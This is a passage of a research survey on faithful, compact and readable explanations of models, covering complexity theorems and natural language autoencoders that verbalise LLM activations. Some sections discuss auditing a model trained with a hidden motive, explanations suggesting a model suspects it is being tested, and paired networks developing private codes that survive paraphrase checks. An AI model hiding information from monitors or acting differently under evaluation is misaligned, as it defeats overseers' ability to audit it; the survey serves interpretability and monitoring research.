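Decision trees are the standard example of a readable model, but finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree's decision is hard. The path that an input follows is always a sufficient reason, and it is easy to read off. In the 890-leaf tree for the tumour forest, no path has more than about 18 tests. But some tests on a path may be unnecessary, so it isn't always the smallest sufficient reason. Finding the smallest one is easy for a weighted vote. One adds features in order of how strongly they support the decision, and stops when the remaining features can't overturn it.

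Barceló and colleagues propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its models' decisions are computationally easier to answer, though they don't claim this is the right definition. It measures how hard an explanation is to compute, not how hard it is to read. A five-feature reason that took a year to compute is as easy to read as one that took a second.

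Allowing some error doesn't make the search easier in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved that deciding whether any set of at most k features fixes the output with a given probability is complete for the class NP^PP. This problem combines a search over sets with a count over inputs, and is probably harder than either task alone. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number above zero. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500. Returning the whole input is always within a factor of 1,000, so an efficient algorithm can't guarantee a much better result. According to Koriche and colleagues, a later proof extends this result to decision trees.

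These are worst-case results, so they leave open whether most decisions are easy to explain. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm that works for most inputs. Let C be the size of the smallest exact sufficient reason, averaged over all inputs. For any chosen ε and δ, the algorithm returns a set of features with error at most ε on a random input with probability at least 1 − δ. The set's size is at most polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/δ, however many features the model has. The running time is polynomial in the same quantities and the number of features.

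The lender's model shows why averaging helps. An exact reason for the applicant who answered "yes" to everything must include all eleven features, but almost everyone else's needs only one or three. For anyone without a steady income, that fact is enough, and for most approved applicants, their income and two "no" answers are enough. The average size is about two features. Blanc and colleagues avoid the hardness results because their algorithm may fail on a few inputs, and because they compare the size of its answer with the model's average rather than with the smallest reason for that input.

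The algorithm uses a decision tree that approximates the model, but builds only the path that the given input follows. At each step, it chooses the feature that makes the output most stable against random changes to the other features. The features on the path are the explanation. If the tree disagrees with the model on at most a fraction εδ/2 of inputs, the paths are unreliable for at most a fraction δ of inputs.

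A theorem by Clifford Smyth guarantees that a suitable tree exists, but the bound on its depth is very loose. The bound grows as C²/ε⁹, where ε is now the tree's own error. For an error of 0.5%, 1/ε⁹ is about 5 × 10²⁰, far more than the number of features in any model. The theorem also assumes that all inputs are equally common. It shows that there is no general barrier to explaining typical decisions efficiently, but it doesn't guarantee a short explanation for any real model. Still, the popular method Anchors, which adds conditions greedily, has no guarantee on size. Blanc and colleagues note that it can return nearly all the features of a model for which C is only 2.

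Koriche and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every input, not only for most. Their explanations are lists of at most k weighted features, with weights that must combine to give exactly the model's output on the input x. Two errors matter:

- The fidelity error is the average squared gap between the explanation's predictions and the model's outputs on random inputs near x. Sampling can estimate it easily.
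- The relevance error is the average squared difference between the model's output on x and its outputs on inputs that the explanation can't tell apart from x. This is what the reader cares about, but it is much harder to compute.

They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error, where σ sets how closely the random inputs cluster around x. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a random input matches x on all k features with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. Even if all of the explanation's errors fall on matching inputs, dividing by this probability increases the error by at most that factor. With five features and σ = 3, each feature changes about 5% of the time and the factor is about 1.3. With σ = 0, each feature changes half the time and the factor is 32. The bound is therefore useful mainly for explanations that cover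 a small neighbourhood. Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is still NP^PP-hard for neural networks.

### Explaining decisions on average

The search becomes much easier if one set of features must work for all inputs. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study sets that make the model's output predictable on average. A set's error is the chance that two random inputs that agree on the features in the set get different outputs.

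The error averaged in this way never rises when the explanation names more features, although the error for a single case can. For the lender's model, adding a second feature to "steady income" nearly doubled the error for one applicant but reduced the average error from 0.967% to 0.961%.

This property makes it reliable to start with all the features and keep removing the one that matters least until removing any more would exceed the allowed error. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for any model and a fixed dataset, this method efficiently finds a set with no unnecessary features. The corresponding task for a single decision remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. If the features are also independent, a similar greedy method finds a set within a constant factor of the smallest. For single decisions, no efficient method can guarantee any bounded factor, even with a dataset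 of one example.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) extends this to inputs beyond a fixed dataset, again assuming independent features. Given a limit of k features, its algorithm finds a set whose error is within a chosen margin of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the total number of features but exponential in k. Koriche and Bounia tested the algorithm on small neural networks trained on nine public datasets with 8 to 20 features each. It found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a greedy method. With k set to five, a run took between 4 and 41 minutes on the five datasets reported in detail, and the greedy method took less than a second.

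Because these networks are small, Koriche and Bounia could also compute the lowest error that any set of a given size can reach:

| What the network classifies | Total features | Lowest error with 3 features | Lowest error with 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 8 | 13.9% | 8.0% |
| Criminal reoffending | 13 | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| Mushrooms | 20 | 23.5% | 18.3% |
| Credit risk | 20 | 24.7% | 21.7% |
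| Tic-tac-toe positions | 9 | 32.6% | 24.9% |

These are true minimums, so for these networks a more faithful explanation of this kind has to include more features. For credit risk, no set of five features gets the error below 21.7%. The figures depend on treating the features as independent, but in real data, features such as age and number of previous offences are related, so fewer might be enough.

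An explanation of this kind shows an applicant that income matters to the lender's decisions in general, but not that a steady income was enough for this approval.

### Does the explanation reveal anything about the model?

An explanation can be faithful and short but give the reader no new information, as in "The model rejected you because its output was 'reject'." *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines a requirement that excludes such explanations. The reader starts with a class of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees with at most three tests on a path. The model's output on one input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more.

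An explanation is informative, by their definition, if the functions that remain form a less complex class than before. They measure a class's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels. They pick n random inputs, label each by a coin toss, and find the function in the class that fits the labels best. The average quality of this best fit is called the Rademacher complexity. If the remaining functions fit random labels as well as the original class did, the explanation is uninformative.

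Günther and colleagues apply this definition to four common kinds of explanation. A gradient explanation shows how fast the output changes with each feature. SHAP assigns each feature part of the difference between this output and the average output. An anchor is a rule such as "income above 65,000 and debt below 30%", together with the share of matching inputs that get the same label. A counterfactual is an input with a different label.

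| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, or a polynomial | linear, or a function with bounded, slowly changing gradients |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
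| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or continuous | a tree of limited depth, or a function that changes at a limited rate |

The proofs show that a flexible class can contain a function that matches the explanation and still fits random labels equally well. For gradients, one can take the function that best fits the random labels and change it only in a tiny region around the explained input, so that its gradient there matches the explanation. The region is too small to contain any of the random inputs, so the function fits their labels as well as before. A similar argument works for SHAP, even though SHAP depends on the model's behaviour over a much wider area. The SHAP scores depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can fit the random labels with leaves so small that they contain no such inputs.

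Some explanations remain informative even for very flexible model classes because they guarantee something about a whole region of inputs. One is an anchor without exceptions, which is a sufficient reason whose conditions may be ranges of values. Another is the nearest input with a different label, which guarantees that every closer input has the same label as the explained input. Practical counterfactual methods return a close input that may not be the nearest, so they don't provide this guarantee. A gradient also becomes informative if the developer guarantees that it changes slowly within a stated distance and the reader knows that the model's gradients are bounded.

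The paper's title overstates its theorems in two ways. First, their condition for an informative explanation concerns what the reader knows about the model, not how simple the model is. A linear model's gradient fully identifies it to a reader who knows the model is linear, but is uninformative to one who knows only that it is differentiable. Second, an uninformative explanation can still be very useful. A reader who knows that an anchor is right for 99% of matching applicants can predict 99% of those decisions. The definition counts the anchor as uninformative because, for any finite list of random labels, some very deep tree could match the list and still have the same 99%. The definition measures which functions the reader can rule out, while simulatability depends on how well the reader can predict the model on the inputs that occur.

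The results are more worrying for gradients and SHAP scores, which come with no such success rate. Günther and colleagues cite *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024), which proves that such scores often fail as tests of a model's properties. They conclude that current methods are unlikely to satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act unless developers also disclose facts such as how smooth the model is. This would make the explanation longer but give the reader a reason to apply it beyond one input.

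### Short explanations are easier to check

Compactness can also help faithfulness, because an outsider can check an explanation only if it applies to more than one case. Dasgupta and colleagues measure faithfulness with two probabilities that both rely on comparing inputs that share an explanation, so there is nothing to compare if every input has its own.

Sometimes no finite sample is enough to estimate how faithful an explainer is. One proof constructs two explainers for the same model that give identical explanations on every finite sample, although one is perfectly faithful and the other scores only 0.5. The same work shows that the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of different explanations the explainer gives.

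In the experiments, one system explained the classification of each film review by highlighting every word in it. This is perfectly faithful by definition, but its estimated score was zero because no two reviews were the same. When a decision tree with 2,048 leaves was used as its own explanation, its estimated score reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples, although the true score was 1. For SHAP scores on census data, the estimated consistency was 0.02. Keeping only the signs of the five largest scores raised the estimate to 0.89, even though discarding detail can't have made the explanations more consistent.

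A longer explanation can be more faithful but have less evidence to confirm it. For one person in the census data, a short anchor applied to 7,438 test records and was right for 95% of them. An anchor with more conditions was right for 98%, but applied to only 1,690 records.

### A three-way impossibility theorem

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove what they call an "impossible trinity". Their theorem covers methods such as SHAP and LIME, which remove features from an input and observe how the output changes. With n features, there are 2^n combinations of kept and removed features. The theorem says that no method can always meet three requirements:

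- Interpretability: the explanation belongs to a set of functions chosen in advance, such as weighted sums of features.
- Consistency: the method gives the same explanation for all the combinations.
- Efficiency: the explanation for a combination gives exactly the model's output on it.

This follows almost directly from the definitions. If one function explains every combination and matches the model on all of them, it is the same function as the model. A model outside the chosen set therefore can't have such an explanation.

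Here, a function counts as "interpretable" if it belongs to a set chosen by the user of the theorem. Membership is all-or-nothing and doesn't depend on a reader, so this interpretability can't be measured and traded against the other two properties. Consistency and efficiency together amount to exact behavioural faithfulness. The theorem therefore shows only that a model has no exact explanation in a language that can't express that model.

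Zhang and colleagues motivate the theorem with a system that recommends insulin doses. A patient has three positive signals, A, B and C, and the system recommends 4 units, explained by weights of 1, 1 and 2. A doctor asks what would happen without C and expects 2 units, but the system recommends 3, explained by weights of 1.5 each for A and B. Weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 would have avoided this inconsistency, because they give the right dose in both cases. The inconsistency would be unavoidable if, for example, the system also recommended 3 units for A alone, 3 for B alone and none without any signals. A and B would then each need a weight of 3, giving 6 units for the two together instead of the recommended 3.

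Adding a term for the combination of A and B would solve the problem but make the explanation longer. With enough such terms, up to 2^n, a formula can match any model on all the combinations. Counting the terms would make the theorem about length and faithfulness, where many current methods could improve. On film reviews and photographs, Zhang and colleagues' algorithms, which allow a little inconsistency, reduced the error by a factor of up to 31.8 compared with other methods.

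### When shallow trees are enough

A positive result shows that greater accuracy doesn't always require greater length. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask how well a decision tree can approximate a yes-or-no classifier when every test in the tree comes from a fixed family of simple concepts. They measure the tree by its depth. If the family is simple enough (technically, if it has bounded VC dimension), they prove that exactly one of three cases holds:

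1. For some distribution of inputs, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
2. Trees can get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no limit on depth that depends only on the accuracy works for all distributions.
3. A fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy and every distribution.

A classifier that outputs "yes" inside a circle of radius 1 illustrates all three cases. If each test can only check which side of a vertical line a point is on, the tree can't distinguish points directly above one another, so it can't approximate the circle. If the lines can run in any direction, the tree can approximate the circle, but it needs more and more lines as the data concentrate around the edge. The last case arises if no data fall in a gap around the circle. If the gap extends from radius 1 to 1.1, the edge of an octagon fits inside it, so eight tests reproduce the classifier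 exactly. A gap that extends only to 1.01 requires a polygon with 23 sides.

For simple families of tests, Bressan and colleagues rule out intermediate cases, such as a depth that grows slowly as the allowed error shrinks. Their proof uses boosting, which combines many weak rules into an accurate majority vote, and shows that the number of rules needed doesn't have to grow with the accuracy. For other families, they prove only that the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

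In the third case, greater faithfulness stops requiring a deeper tree beyond a certain point. However, the theorem doesn't give the fixed depth or a way to find the tree, and the tree may have to change with the distribution of inputs. The theorem also adds nothing new for models with a finite number of yes-or-no features. These always fall into the third case because a tree that tests all d features is exact and has depth d, but following it may mean reading the whole input.

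## What happens when readable text is trained to carry a model's internal state?

The explanations in the last section named features of an input, and anyone could test them by running the model on other inputs. A language model's internal state is harder to explain because it is a list of thousands of numbers with no agreed meaning. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that trains one copy of a model to describe such a state in English and another to rebuild the state from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls the pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Its training rewards fidelity, limits length and discourages unreadable text, so it tests fairly directly whether one text can be faithful, compact and readable.

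### How the method works

An NLA uses three copies of the language model under study. The target model stays fixed, and researchers record its activation at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, as it reads a particular token. The verbaliser, a complete copy, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of a word's numerical representation, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the chosen layer, reads only the verbaliser's text, and a learned adjustment turns its final state into an estimate of the original activation.

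The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Training starts with supervised examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need to know to predict the word that follows each one. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the target model's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

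Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can accurately recover the activation. The reconstructor trains on the descriptions the verbaliser writes during this stage. For the Claude models, the FVE rose to 0.6–0.8, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

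The reconstruction reward doesn't require the text to be in English. Initial supervised training teaches the verbaliser a readable style, and a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence discourages it from leaving that style. The penalty grows as the verbaliser's word probabilities move away from those it had after the supervised training. Unlike the perception constraint in compression, this penalty applies to the text itself. The text is also capped at under 500 tokens. The activations come from longer texts than that, so the verbaliser can't copy out everything the target model has read.

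The verbaliser and the reconstructor are trained together, but the people who read the explanations take no part, so a text that lets the reconstructor recover the model's internal state may still be false as a person would read it.

### What training does to the text

The explanations carry information about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any more. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits to the rest of the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

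In another test, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools.

Readability was harder to maintain. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Runs with the supervised start didn't do this, but their writing still got steadily worse during training.

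Some of that decline was avoidable. The researchers trained the published NLAs with a logarithm applied to the reward to reduce the influence of rare, very large errors, and a later change to the method made the logarithm unnecessary. In informal experiments without it, training was slower, but writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same FVE.

The explanations also contain confabulated claims. For a passage on Korean history, an NLA explanation included a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were accurate 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for details. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. Anthropic therefore reads the explanations for their themes and tries to confirm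 findings by other methods.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could detect false claims by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although individual results were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though one might expect this difference to reduce it.

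### Three judges

A single quality score would hide these opposite movements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used three judges, all the same language model but with different information:

- The utility judge sees only the explanation. It answers questions about the source text, picks the text's real continuation from ten candidates, and predicts whether the target model will answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification.
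- The source-support judge sees the explanation and the source text. It splits the explanation into single claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or unsupported. It skips predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation.
- The writing judge sees only the explanation and counts defects in clarity, coherence and economy.

In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation listed his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The source-support judge flagged these names as invented, and the writing judge flagged them as conflicting with one another. A reader would still learn from the explanation that the text was revealing somebody's real name.

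Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. To check that the explanations conveyed more than the general topic, they paired each source text with a similar one that has the opposite answer to some question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" After the initial supervised training, the judge was typically two to three times as likely to answer correctly when given the explanation of the source text as when given the explanation of the paired text. Within a few hundred further training updates, this ratio rose to between 3 and 11.

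Confabulation and bad writing increased too. Lek and colleagues combined them in one index:

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

R is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the supervised start. Across training, this index correlated with the FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma.

These correlations are weaker evidence of a tradeoff than they look, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. The index also combines writing defects with bad claims. Writing defects roughly doubled or more, while the share of bad claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points from an already high level, so most of the rise in the index must come from worse writing.

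Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were unsupported or contradicted. The utility judge used the same explanations to answer 79–86% of the questions about the source correctly and to pick the right continuation 97–99% of the time.

### Does training increase confabulation?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training, but it rose in the studies by Lek and colleagues and by Zhang and Turner. In Zhang and Turner's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims that were true of the text fell from 21% after the initial supervised training to 7.6% at the end.

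The studies disagree less than they seem to. The rise was around 10 percentage points in both studies that found one, and in both most claims were already false or unsupported before the reconstruction reward had any influence. None of the three found that training on reconstruction alone makes a normally started NLA more truthful. The studies also differ in the size of the target models, the judges, the definition of a claim and the length limit, which was 150 tokens in Zhang and Turner's study. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the reason for the different trends is unknown.

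The initial supervised training probably causes much of the confabulation. Claude wrote the training summaries with the text in view, so they are full of names and quotations. The verbaliser learns to write in the same style but receives only one activation, which may not contain those details, so it has to guess. Its guesses resemble the details invented by posterior sampling, which fills a gap with one specific possibility.

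### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property. A state can be rebuilt from a text that identifies it, even if the text is wrong about what the state does. Their example explanation makes two claims, that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the state. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

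They interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. Deleting a false claim related to the source text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim. This would be expected if the reconstruction depended on how close a claim is to the text, but not if it depended only on whether the claim is true. On this reading, true claims help most because they are usually the closest to the text.

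One of Zhang and Turner's experiments supports this argument. They asked Claude to write false summaries and used them for an NLA's initial supervised training. At the end of that stage, its FVE was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for an NLA that started on normal summaries. Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap, raising the FVEs to 0.68 and 0.70, but 99.3% of the claims from the NLA that started on false summaries were still false.

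The training did remove text that didn't help the reconstructor. In another run, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the explanations in fewer than 100 iterations, presumably because it took up scarce tokens and was the same for every activation. False statements that vary with the activation can survive, because the reconstructor can learn which activations they go with.

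Zhang and Turner suggest another possible reason for the high score. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the passage about that word matters most for reconstruction. An NLA that started on only this passage reached an FVE of 0.67.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well a released NLA's own reconstructor can distinguish the NLA's account of a conversation from its accounts of other conversations, and from copies with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". In each comparison, the account that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more closely won. The original account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other conversations, but only 60.2% of those with altered copies. The 95% interval for the second figure, based on 35 conversations, is 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result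 is compatible with guessing.

The reconstructor hardly responds to such small changes. Its output was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and changing one claim increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

A weakness of this experiment is that Denamganaï assumes the NLA's original account is true. The target model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the source-support judge used by Lek and colleagues rejected 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for that model. Some of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and on those even a perfect test of truth would score close to chance.

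*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) avoids this problem by testing only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction, which is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the general subject.

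All these checks concern claims about the source text, but auditors care more about claims about what the model is thinking, which nobody can check directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indirectly tested one such claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. The explanations mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use. Making the prompts more realistic reduced these mentions or left them unchanged, and pushing the model's activations in the direction associated with being tested increased them. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use, but point out that it could represent an artificial-looking prompt or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested.

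### Private codes

Two networks that train together may also develop a code that only they understand. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï had an outside model reword the explanations. The median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way toward another conversation's reconstruction, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2%.

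These tests would detect a code that relies on unusual wording, but not one made of ordinary sentences with false meanings. For example, if the verbaliser always wrote "a king" when the text was about taxes, the French translation would contain "un roi", and the reconstructor could still decode it.

Dingeto tested for this kind of code by having a separately trained reconstructor read the explanations. The test used toy models whose inputs came from fixed templates, so the truth of every claim was known exactly. All five standard runs produced private codes. In the parts of the explanations that carried a code, the original reconstructor depended on 53–89% of the claims, while the independent one depended on only 8–23%. True claims still influenced both, so the difference wasn't just due to the independent reconstructor being worse. It is unclear how common such codes are in NLAs for large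 models.

### A reward for more than the average

Lek and colleagues identified that a correct, informative description can fail to increase the reconstruction reward. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and points north, south, east or west with equal probability. A description correctly says that it points east or west, which rules out half the possibilities. If the reconstructor guesses east, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without any description, the same guess gives equally likely errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

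In general, the best achievable error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. East and west average to zero, and so do all four directions. A verbaliser can therefore add true and useful information without improving its score.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. In the four-direction example, if the noisy arrow points roughly north-east, a description that rules out north moves the estimate towards east. The reward adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. Apart from a term that is the same for every description, it is a lower bound on how probable the description makes the true activation. The description in the example now scores about one bit.

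The table compares Anthropic's released NLAs, the versions Lek and colleagues trained with the ordinary reward, and Flow-NLA. The behaviour score (macro-F1) gives equal weight to answering, refusing and asking for clarification.

| Target model | Method | Questions about the source answered correctly | Behaviour score | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
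| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 82.7% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| | Ordinary reward | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 84.7% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| | Ordinary reward | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary reward | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

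Compared with training on the ordinary reward, Flow-NLA produces better-written explanations with fewer false claims. They are about as useful on most measures, though they predict the behaviour of Qwen and Apertus slightly less well. Most of the confabulation remains, with 61–73% of claims still unsupported or contradicted. During training, that share stayed near or below its level after the supervised start, so Flow-NLA mainly kept the explanations from getting worse and did less to correct what the supervised start had taught.

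The four-direction argument doesn't explain why there would be fewer false claims. The new reward still measures only how well the text predicts the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour unsupported wording. They also caution that their runs differed in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

### A reward for true claims

A more direct remedy is to reward explanations for being true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) first built tests that resemble an auditor's work and ran them on NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B. One test measures whether explanations reveal facts that the model has picked up but can't reliably report, such as the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the NLA's explanations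 than from the text itself.

Every test score improved over the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, but longer training had mixed effects. The explanations became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such facts do little to help rebuild the activation, so training fills the limited text with facts that help more.

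They then trained for 50 more iterations with an additional reward based on Claude Opus 4.8's rating of each explanation's accuracy. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The only clear loss was that the explanations less reliably mentioned concepts the researchers had injected into the model.

In an earlier experiment, penalising false claims throughout training made the explanations vague. One source text described a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's explanation described a student organisation at UC Berkeley and a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. The explanation from the NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting", which is true but much less specific. Penalising false claims only in a short final phase mostly avoided this problem, raising a vagueness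 rating only from 3.2 to 3.6.

A verbaliser can also score well by quoting the source text. A quotation is true, short and readable, but it adds no usable information for someone who already has the text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbaliser the activations at 12 consecutive tokens, its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the source instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-token NLA.

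### Changing the model instead

Dingeto changes the target model and leaves the NLA's training as it is. The method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors to the model during its training. These learn to predict chosen facts, such as which words appeared recently, from the model's activations. The model learns to keep those facts easy to read while it learns to predict text.

In the toy models, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the gain was partial. About 44–46% of the context words stated in the explanations were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP. The gap between the share of words the reconstruction depended on and the share that were true narrowed only from 0.42 to 0.33.

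The activations contained more information than the explanations conveyed. A separate linear probe, a simple program that reads the activation directly, ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. The probe is therefore a more reliable way to check a chosen fact than the explanation. Keeping 64 words readable had no clear effect on the model's prediction loss, but keeping 512 readable raised it by 0.14–0.20 nats.

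RECAP replaces the model with one that is easier to explain but worse at prediction. A test of whether faithfulness, compactness and human comprehensibility must conflict would have to keep the model fixed, so RECAP doesn't provide one. It also covers only facts chosen in advance, and the benefit fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developer maintains it.

### A necessary tradeoff or a flawed reward?

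Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction must bring more confabulation and worse writing. Most of the evidence suggests that the training signal causes these problems, because current NLAs can clearly be improved. Zhang and Turner's two NLAs had nearly the same FVE under the same length limit, but one made true claims about ten times as often as the other. Removing a logarithm improved the writing at the same FVE. Flow-NLA and the short accuracy phase both reduced false claims without a large loss of usefulness.

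The garbled runs don't prove a necessary conflict either. Unreadable text was an easy way to increase the reward in those runs, but readable text may not have reached its limit. The surprisal bound implies that such a limit exists for any fixed length and familiarity of wording, but nobody has calculated it for these models.

Requiring every claim to be true still leaves the verbaliser fewer texts to choose from, so whatever the reward, it can't raise the best FVE possible at a given length and may lower it. Suppose an activation records that a passage concerns some minister at the Korean court but not which one. An invented two-word name might bring the reconstructor close to the activation, while a true description would need a longer phrase. The vague explanations in Bazzani and Mossing's first attempt may result from this restriction, or training may have favoured vague claims because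 they are hard to mark as false. To find out which, researchers would have to measure the highest FVE that fully truthful explanations can reach at several length limits, which none of these studies attempted.

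## How do accounts of a network's internal parts fare on all three?

A natural language autoencoder describes an internal state in prose, much of which is false. Other methods divide the state, or the network itself, into parts that a program can run. Researchers can then count the parts and measure how well a selection of them reproduces the model. Someone still has to work out what each part means, and researchers test that step much less.

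A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder to find parts that are easier to interpret. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of strengths for thousands of "features", nearly all of them zero. Each feature has its own direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up these directions, each weighted by its feature's strength. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises feature activity. A person or a language model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it.

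### The sparsest dictionary is not the shortest description

Researchers often use the number of active features as a proxy for interpretability. Ayonrinde and colleagues count bits instead. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, then describing one activation takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

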